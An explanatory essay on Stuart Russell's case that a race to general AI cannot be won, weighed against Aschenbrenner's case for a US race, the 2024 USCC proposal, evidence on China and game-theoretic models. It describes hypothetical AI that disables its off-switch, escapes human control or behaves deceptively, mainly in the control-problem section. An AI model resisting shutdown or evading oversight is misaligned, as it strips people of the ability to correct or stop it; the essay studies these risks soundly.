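# Stuart Russell's argument that a race to general AI cannot be won

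## Russell's argument in Human Compatible and his 2023 Senate testimony

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook first published in 1995. He argues that countries have nothing to gain by competing to be the first to build AI as capable as people. In his view, everyone can have the benefits if people can control such machines, but every country loses, including the first to build them, if people cannot.

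Russell (2019) made this argument in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, when the idea of an AI race between nations was already familiar. The United States, China, France, Britain and the European Union had announced large investments in AI, and in 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

### General-purpose AI and the control problem

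The race is to build general-purpose AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell defined AGI as machines that match or exceed human abilities "in every relevant dimension". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in virtually every field. Russell expects little gap between the two. In *If We Succeed*, a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he pointed out that computers have huge advantages in speed, memory and the amount they can take in, so a machine with human breadth would almost certainly be far ahead of people in many areas. He therefore sees dangers in "human-level" AI that one might expect only from superintelligence.

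The control problem is how humans can keep power, permanently, over machines more capable than themselves. Russell thinks it is unsolved because of how his field has defined success. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a machine counts as intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve the goals people give it. That works for chess, where checkmate is easy to define, but outside such games people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a fast-acting catalyst, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

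People may not be able to switch the machine off. A machine that has to fetch coffee will fail if someone turns it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable the switch. The same holds for almost any fixed objective, even without malice or a built-in survival instinct. The result would be loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own ends and humans can no longer correct or stop them. Russell thinks large language models make the problem worse because they may absorb human goals as they learn to imitate human writing. He told the senators that nobody knows which goals those might be.

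Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and must learn it from their behavior. Such a machine has some reason to accept being switched off, because a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something unwanted. But people often act against their own preferences, change them over time and disagree with each other, and Russell lists these as open research problems. In 2023 he still considered the technology far from ready to be a required design.

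### The argument against racing

The argument takes up little more than a page of *Human Compatible*, on pages 182 and 183. Russell first concedes that Putin's remark is "essentially correct", because advanced AI would raise productivity and speed up innovation in almost every area, and a country that did not share it could outcompete any rival nation or bloc. He then notes that Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable", and adds that it would be rather pointless too. Human-level AI is not a zero-sum game, he writes, and "nothing is lost by sharing it". But competing to be first without having solved the control problem is a negative-sum game: "The payoff for everyone is minus ..."

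In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss, as when two people bet on a coin toss. In a negative-sum game, the players together end up worse off. Russell needs a stronger claim than that, since a war can be negative-sum and still leave the victor richer. The word "everyone" rules out a victor here, because a machine that had escaped human control would be no safer for the country that built it than for any other. Taken literally, an infinite loss causes problems in any calculation of risks, but the argument can be read as saying only that losing control is the worst possible outcome.

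Russell does not number his premises. They can be put as follows:

Russell's first premise is that if people can control human-level AI, a country with a monopoly on it would lose nothing by sharing it.

Premise 2: If people cannot control it, building it ruins everyone, including whoever builds it first.

Premise 3: Competition to be first moves effort from control to capability, and so makes ruin more likely.

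Conclusion: It makes no sense to compete to be first.

The argument is much weaker without premise 3. If the premise is true, racing affects whether the machines will be controllable, because researchers have to work out how to control them and a race leaves less time and money for that work. A government that accepted only the other two premises could think racing has no effect on control, and so regard a race as a harmless waste of money.

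Russell takes the general point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that competition would favor raw capability over control. Russell illustrates it with self-driving cars. The first manufacturer to release a fully autonomous vehicle gains a huge market advantage, which then grows because more cars on the road provide more data for improving the system. A ride-hailing company such as Uber could quickly go out of business if a competitor released one first. According to Russell, the result was a race in which careful engineering seemed to matter less than "snazzy demos, talent grabs, and premature rollouts".

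This is decent evidence for premise 3, though it comes from a single industry. It is harder to reconcile with premise 1, because the car race has a winner, who takes the market while others go out of business. A company would therefore be right to think that being first is profitable as long as nothing goes badly wrong. Russell's remark about a pointless monopoly concerns nations, and it is not obvious that the companies building AI have any reason to agree with it.

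Russell also gives a reason why competitors might take more care. He imagines a household robot that finds the refrigerator empty and cooks the family cat for the children's dinner. Within hours the domestic-robot industry is out of business. Because one company's carelessness can ruin its rivals, companies have a motive to agree on safety standards. Russell cites the Partnership on AI, a consortium that included nearly all the leading technology firms, as a sign that they had begun to do so. He thought the same might be starting between states, since China's declared policy was to cooperate in preventing threats from AI. So in 2019 he saw pressures in both directions, and he offered no measurements to support his judgment that the harmful one would prevail.

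Russell condemns those who compete "without first solving the control problem", but a determined racer could also reply that it will solve the problem along the way, or that the machines may turn out to be manageable. The three premises don't rule out either possibility. To answer, Russell has to rely on the Midas reasoning. He writes that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". Someone who finds that too strong can still accept the argument as a claim about odds, but would then want to know how much a race worsens them.

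Russell did not conclude in 2019 that AI research should stop. He thought a ban was unlikely and would be hard to enforce, partly because nobody knew in advance which ideas and equations to prohibit. He wanted researchers to work out safe designs before governments attempted general regulation. He had given up that order by the time he asked the Senate for binding rules in 2023.

### What the technology is worth, and whether sharing it is free

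Russell supports premise 1 in an earlier chapter, on pages 98 to 102. He estimates what general-purpose AI would be worth if it only gave everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which he sets at the 88th percentile in the United States, or $100,000 a year in 2016. World output per head that year was $10,133. Raising everyone to that standard would increase annual world output almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, a gain of $674 trillion.

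To put a single price on a stream of future income, economists discount each year's income according to how far off it is. For a constant stream that never ends, the calculation reduces to dividing the yearly amount by the discount rate. Russell uses 5 percent:

$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion

He rounds this to $13,500 trillion. That figure is for an increase that arrives all at once. In a note, he gives $9,400 trillion if the increase takes ten years to phase in and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty.

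The "14 quadrillion dollars" in his written testimony is the same estimate rounded up (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). At the hearing he said "at least $14 quadrillion", but the phased-in values do not support "at least". The estimate does leave out anything new that AI might invent, though, since the tenfold rise comes entirely from using existing technology more effectively and at greater scale. Russell describes it as a ballpark figure in very crude terms, which is enough for his purposes. He told the senators that roughly $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, which over a full year is less than a thousandth of one percent of the estimated value.

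By these numbers, a year's delay also lowers the value by about $640 trillion. The whole world bears that loss, and it is the same whichever country arrives first, so it gives humanity a reason to hurry but gives no one country a reason to be ahead. That reason to hurry is not decisive. Even if ruin were no worse than losing the money, a year's delay would be worth it if it raised the chance of keeping control from 80 percent to anything above 84.

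Russell says everyone would get a share through "everything as a service". Traveling from Europe to Australia was once dangerous and took years of planning, but can now be arranged with a few taps on a phone. General-purpose AI would make whatever else people need as easy to get. In principle, "politics and economics aside", anyone could call on software agents and robots to design a bridge, improve crop yields or cook dinner for a hundred guests. Output per person would rise because a few people can oversee many machines. If ten people run a fleet of a thousand self-driving taxis, each person produces a hundred times as much transportation as a single driver. Russell says that with so much available, fighting for a larger share would be like fighting over who gets the most digital copies of a newspaper.

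Economists call something like a digital newspaper a non-rival good, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others. Russell describes such a good without using the term. The description fits software and know-how better than it fits physical goods. A bridge takes steel, and the system that designs it runs on chips. Russell notes in his testimony that very few producers can make high-end chips, and that their plants cost tens of billions of dollars. Copying a finished AI system costs next to nothing, but running it for eight billion people would be expensive. As long as chips are scarce, a country that shares its computing power has less left for itself.

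Russell sets several limits on the premise. Land and raw materials are finite, so not everyone can have a mansion in a private park. Status is also finite, because only 1 percent of people can be in the top 1 percent of anything, and he hopes that cultures will gradually attach less importance to pride and envy. Russell later added human attention to these limits and warned that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology and its benefits. In his testimony, he said that conflicts over the necessities of life could fall drastically, because AI would generate unlimited wealth, but that more competition for land and resources must be expected, because richer societies would want more of both. He did not tell the senators which effect he thought would be larger. National power, like status, is relative, and the American advocates of a national race based their case on this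 in 2024.

Misuse is a separate difficulty, because even a well-designed system could fall into the hands of someone who removed its safeguards. In 2022 Russell was not optimistic about preventing that. In his 2023 testimony, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he compared companies that release powerful models for anyone to download to a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, which ought to bear some of the liability if a customer made a bomb. This comparison is hard to reconcile with "nothing is lost by sharing it", unless countries share only the machines' output, such as medicines, designs and services. But then somebody has to keep the machines, and everybody else depends on that party's continued generosity. *Human Compatible* does not say who it should be. If it is a single country, the arrangement looks much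 like the monopoly that Putin objected to.

### Russell's answers on China

At the hearing on July 25, 2023, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked which countries were closest to the United States in developing AI, and whether China was one of them. Russell answered that the closest competitor was probably the United Kingdom, because of its universities and DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London. He had visited the main Chinese institutions working on AGI a month before, and he felt that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said the Chinese had mostly built "copycat systems", which were not nearly as good as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

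Russell saw some strengths in China's AI effort. Its government had publicly declared the goal of leading the world and was probably spending more public money than the American government, though private investment was smaller. He considered Chinese companies extremely good at recognizing voices, faces and even people's gait. He had sat on a panel at an award ceremony for the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups, and he thought state security was the main customer of about 40 of them. In his view, China fell short in basic research because numerical publication targets left academics no freedom to think about the most important problems.

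All of this concerns who was ahead in mid-2023, not whether being ahead is worth anything. A lead could still be useful because it gives the leader time, a reason that premise 1 leaves out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case when he testified alongside Russell before the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said that if the United States secured its supply of chips, it would have "breathing room" to impose rigorous standards on its own companies without giving up its lead. Someone who accepts premises 2 and 3 could agree with him, provided that the leader spends the time on control.

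Russell's written testimony comes closer to the argument of the book. He wrote that every state has a clear interest in AI systems that stay safe and entirely under human control, so an international agreement should be possible, as it was for nuclear safety and for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. This applies premise 2 to diplomacy. Rivals who distrust each other can still cooperate to avoid a disaster that would destroy them both. It is harder to persuade them that a rival with controllable AI would share it, and their common fear of disaster does not help with that.

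## The case for a national race: Aschenbrenner and the 2024 Manhattan Project proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher fired by OpenAI, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers. He therefore stands to profit from the build-out he recommends. He agrees with Russell that a close race is dangerous, but thinks the United States should respond by winning by a wide margin.

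### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expected it to take over AI research and produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Russell could accept this, except perhaps the dates, since he also expects little gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

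Aschenbrenner makes the case for a national race in a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, developing weapons day and night. They might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If a century of progress takes a decade, a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would have a lead of about the same size.

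Such a lead would give one state a decisive advantage, large enough to overpower all others. Aschenbrenner thinks this advantage would probably hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

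Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead. He believed China could probably make good enough AI chips in large numbers within a few years, and he noted that in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also considered security at American laboratories so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms or a finished system.

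Aschenbrenner fears what a dictator would do with superintelligence. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order. Perfectly obedient robots would remove that check, and a regime that also had mass surveillance and reliable lie detection could last forever. He says his worry does not depend on American values being better. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants societies to remain able to correct their mistakes. This is a more serious reason for a national race than patriotism, but it is also a reason to oppose an American monopoly, which a would-be dictator in Washington could use in the same way.

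The last part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that a large lead would give developers time for safety work. He thinks that during an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, they may have to stop for six months or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop at all.

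Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly broke an agreement could win everything. He would therefore have the United States negotiate only once it was clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for rules to ensure safety and prevent the spread of dangerous technology. He models this deal on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology.

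### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner's view of loss of control is close to Russell's. In a chapter abstract reproduced by BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he calls reliable control of much smarter systems an unsolved technical problem and writes that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He also thinks the problem can be solved, and he expects China to compete whatever the United States does. Washington would then have to choose between a close race and one it leads comfortably. Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* is advice to all countries together, and does not cover what one country should do if the others refuse to stop.

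The plan works only if researchers can solve the control problem before the lead runs out. If they need ten years, a two-year lead helps little, and whoever is ahead is the first to lose control. Aschenbrenner gives the six-month delay as an example and doesn't support it with an estimate. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach checks the essay's forecasts and considers them better on computing and energy than on politics. He also thinks that later research on deceptive behavior by AI systems weakens the essay's optimism about safety.

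The leader also has to get through the period just before it wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the leader win without starting a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. The objection is stronger if he is right about decisive advantage, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent within months would have a strong motive to act first. Aschenbrenner concedes in a note that there would be a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters.

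Rendall and colleagues do not think war is likely in every case. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm a government just as much.

Even a leader whose rivals leave it alone must be willing to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment.

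A government that believes its secrets are leaking cannot know how far ahead it is, so it cannot know how long it can stop without losing its lead.

Safety work may also need less of a lead than Aschenbrenner supposes. In November 2025 Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, argued that the effect of safety work on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If so, American companies could take more care now without losing their position. But Aschenbrenner has in mind a six-month halt during an intelligence explosion, which would use up far more of their lead. Researchers have also used game theory to study whether a lead reduces the risk.

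### The Manhattan Project proposal and Tegmark's reply

The idea of a national race reached Congress five months after the essays appeared. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, delivered its annual report on November 19, 2024 (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). A chapter of the full report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the secretary of defense would give the project priority for supplies.

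The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part describes human-level AI and the second comes close to superintelligence, so it is unclear which the program was supposed to build.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, justified the urgency by telling Reuters that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, as quoted in the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. The commission's evidence was mostly about industry. It found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and it thought China was unlikely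 to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips with current technology.

The commission also described a large Chinese effort. State-led investment in semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and a 2017 national plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Huawei said that one of its chips performed up to 80 percent as well as Nvidia's A100 in training language models. The commission noted that military uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does, so a chip shortage might not hold back China's armed forces very much.

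All this is good evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, but it is weak support for a crash program. Such a program makes sense only if China is close to AGI or trying hard to get there, and if the United States could control the AGI it built. The commission's key findings on AI do not describe a Chinese AGI project, and none of the actions it recommended to Congress for the program deals with control.

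Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, replied the next day in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), writing that "an AGI race is a suicide race". He argued that a system better than people at thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and competitors in a race would have no opportunity to learn how, so the AI would win.

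Tegmark makes Russell's argument with less room for doubt and overstates how many experts agree with it. He wrote that the world's leading experts agree there is no way to predict or control such a system. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, which is an alarming share but still a minority. Tegmark also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, although its recommendation does not address that question.

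Tegmark wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science and defense instead, to reinforce its leadership. He therefore accepts that a country can gain from being ahead in AI that it controls. Supporters of a national project say much the same about superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes an unmatched strategic advantage for whoever "builds and controls" it. The two sides disagree about whether anyone who wins a race to superintelligence could control it.

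### Relative gains and the limits of sharing

If people can control the technology, Russell's argument against a race depends on his claim that a country loses nothing by sharing it. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year, and AI multiplies output by ten, as Russell estimates. If the first country to build it shares it, both produce 1,000. If it doesn't, it produces 1,000 and its rival still produces 100. The leader produces 1,000 either way, so Russell is right in material terms, but by sharing, the leader gives up a ten-to-one advantage over its rival.

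Security depends on relative gains, or advantage over a rival, because an army is strong or weak only in comparison with another. Russell grants this when he agrees with Putin that a country with general AI could outcompete any rival that lacked it. A government may want superiority because it fears what the other side would do with it, and abundance will not reduce that fear.

The best reply Russell could make is that a leader could share the products of AI, such as medicines, without sharing its military uses. Aschenbrenner's promised deal with China would work this way. Other countries could receive much of the rise in living standards that Russell calculates, while the leader stayed safe. This preserves much of the sharing premise, because a country that already feels secure has little reason to keep a cancer drug from everyone else.

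However, civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Aschenbrenner expects the robot factories that bring economic growth to also make drones and interceptors, so a cautious leader would also limit what its rival could manufacture. Computing power is scarce too, and Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run will matter for its economy much as labor does today.

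Another problem with the reply is that the country that comes second would have no defense if a less generous government took over in the leading one. Each country therefore has a reason to want to be first even when the control problem has been solved, so Russell's sharing premise is too strong as he states it. His case against racing has to rest mainly on the danger of losing control. The objection does not weaken that argument, because relative gains are worthless to a country that has lost control of its machines.

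How much a country should fear coming second depends on whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The Gulf War is a weak guide because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner's account of how superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent is conjecture. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If these skeptics are right, second place would be unpleasant but survivable, and avoiding it would justify much less risk.

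### What companies and governments share

Companies already give away powerful AI. In 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the trained system and run it. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) treats the model as a sign that China has become one of the world's leading AI powers. The release supports Russell on one point, because another copy costs almost nothing. But nobody has yet given away a system that offered a decisive advantage, and companies' current behavior is weak evidence of whether a state would. Anyone who downloads a model can also put it to military use, so open release is not the selective sharing that could answer the relative-gains objection.

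In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, both of which are hard to copy. Transformer attributes this partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. In December 2025 President Trump said he would license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended it on the ground that AI progress had plateaued, but progress in 2026 has disproved that claim.

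The looser policy was still a way of competing. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. On this view, selling chips to a rival keeps it dependent. Both administrations treated American technology as a source of advantage over China, though neither policy proves that sharing would harm the United States.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

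In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted what China would do "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, but he did not claim that China was already making an all-out attempt to build it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had gone further in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

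China's published plans give little support to the idea that it is racing to build AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the main outline of national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also found no concerted state effort to pool computing power, which a serious national attempt would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and public offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

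Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgment in October 2026. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, or public signs that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two findings are not fully independent.

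Chinese state and party media do discuss the dangers. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) warned in February against letting AI development become an arms race. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, discussed superintelligence in the party's newspaper in January, in Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*. According to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July that people must not forget their responsibility to control AI, and that it had always carried a risk of replacing humans and causing their extinction. The authorities evidently tolerate such warnings, but that does not mean they are acting on them.

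Chinese officials also want AI to advance quickly. Yu Xiaohui, president of a Chinese government research academy, wrote in the party journal Qiushi that Xi Jinping regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). In September, the day before Xi was due to meet Trump, Rapley wrote in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) that Beijing took many AI risks more seriously than Washington did but had no intention of slowing down. AI that could accelerate its own development did not appear imminent in China, so Chinese officials treated the danger as America's to deal with. Rapley compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon.

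The public evidence therefore suggests that China is developing AI as fast as it usefully can but has not made superintelligence a national goal. This evidence does not rule out a secret program, and even without a national goal, a country that follows the leaders closely might reach superintelligence soon after them. American policy could also change China's aims. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained about the Trump administration's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

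## Testing the argument with game theory, from 2025

A country's decision to race depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and the evidence about China is consistent with very different expectations. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions like this, where one side's best choice depends on what the other side does. Since the start of 2025, several researchers have used it to study whether racing to superintelligence is in a country's own interest.

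### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. If the AI race has this structure, each country does better by racing whether or not its rival does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to hold back is then unreliable, because each side gains by breaking it.

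In a trust dilemma, each country does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. Restraint can last because neither side gains by ending it. But a race can start if one country wrongly believes that the other has begun racing.

Advocates of racing often write as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one of them as saying, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

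### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which appeared online in January 2025, argues that the race is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates of racing two assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be disastrous.

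One reason is the risk of preventive war. A rival that fears for its nuclear deterrent may attack the project's data centers. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not realize what superintelligence means, in which case there is no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but the construction, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety, because any lead long enough to be useful would also frighten the country that is behind.

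If AI can provide a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep pace or intervene if AI improved gradually. Existing methods of control might then stop working, and researchers would have very little time to develop new ones. Even if the leap went well, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country, which would defeat the aim of defending democracy.

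Katzke and Futerman summarize the choice in a payoff table. Applied to the United States and China, with the American payoff first, it reads:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

They print the 2 and the 0 the other way round. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, that order makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. But their text makes clear that they mean a trust dilemma.

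Let p be the chance that China holds back. With these payoffs, holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that methods for checking compliance could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. But they chose the 10 as an illustration, and the result depends on it. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the United States would have to be more than 50 percent sure that China would hold back.

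Their other example fits their argument less well, because it shows that a threat to all humanity does not automatically make states cooperate. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks China is 20 percent likely to build superintelligence instead. It considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad. Since building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 percent chance, the United States builds and risks everyone's survival.

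The example's result reverses if the United States thinks China is less than 10 percent likely to go ahead, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize trust so much. It also reverses if human extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance. They mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, and they say their argument does not depend on his view. That is true only where there is enough trust, because without it a state that fears its rival as much as extinction will race.

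### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. A state values its own dominance at +1, its rival's dominance at −1, mutual restraint at 0 and loss of control at −L. The chance of losing control is 20 percent if one side races and 30 percent if both do. If nobody loses control, a lone racer wins, and two racers are equally likely to win. The state's expected payoffs are:

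It races alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × L = 0.8 − 0.2L

Only its rival races: 0.8 × (−1) − 0.2 × L = −0.8 − 0.2L

Both race: 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × L = −0.3L

Both hold back: 0

If the rival holds back, racing is better when 0.8 − 0.2L is greater than 0, which means L is below 4. If the rival races, racing is better when −0.3L is greater than −0.8 − 0.2L, which means L is below 8.

| Loss of control (L) | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Game |
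|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 4 and 8 | Hold back | Race | Trust dilemma |
| Above 8 | Hold back | Hold back | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

Someone who takes human extinction seriously will probably put L far above 8. But Aschenbrenner also thinks that loss of control could be catastrophic, so L is probably not his main disagreement with Russell. They differ more over the risk estimates of 20 and 30 percent. The threshold of 8 comes from assuming that a second racer adds ten percentage points of risk. If it added only one point, the threshold would be 80.

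Advocates of racing also argue that a careful state makes the race safer by joining it. Suppose its entry lowers the risk from 20 percent to 15. At L = 100, the expected loss is then 15 from racing and 20.8 from holding back, so the state should race, and a larger L doesn't change that. This is the strongest argument for a national race. It works only if the rival will race anyway, because for large L mutual restraint is still better than any race. It also requires the careful state to stay careful under pressure and not make its rival hurry.

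Abraham and colleagues leave out this question. In their model, the country that reaches AGI first receives A, the other receives B, and both pay a cost c if either one accelerates. A country that does not accelerate still has a chance x, less than half, of beating one that does. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If that gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, a trust dilemma. Restraint is never the best response to a rival that accelerates, because the rival alone imposes the full cost on both countries. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the danger were greater when both countries accelerated.

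Their formula does show what the sharing Russell describes could achieve. If the leader shared everything, B would equal A, nobody would gain by being first, and any risk at all would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But the rival would have to believe in advance that the leader would share.

In a version with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that countries can sustain restraint more easily while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. So restraint may be hardest to sustain just before AGI arrives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends models of this kind to dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

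None of these calculations works if L is infinite, as in Russell's phrase "minus infinity". A 20 percent chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 30 percent chance, or a chance of one in a billion. A state whose rival was racing could not rank holding back above joining in, or a careful laboratory above a reckless one. Only an option with no risk would rank higher, and no government has one as long as somebody else might build the machine. Russell's case therefore needs a very large but finite loss and a claim about how much racing increases the risk. He makes such a claim but does not put a number on it.

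### How competition can erode safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already modeled how a race affects safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

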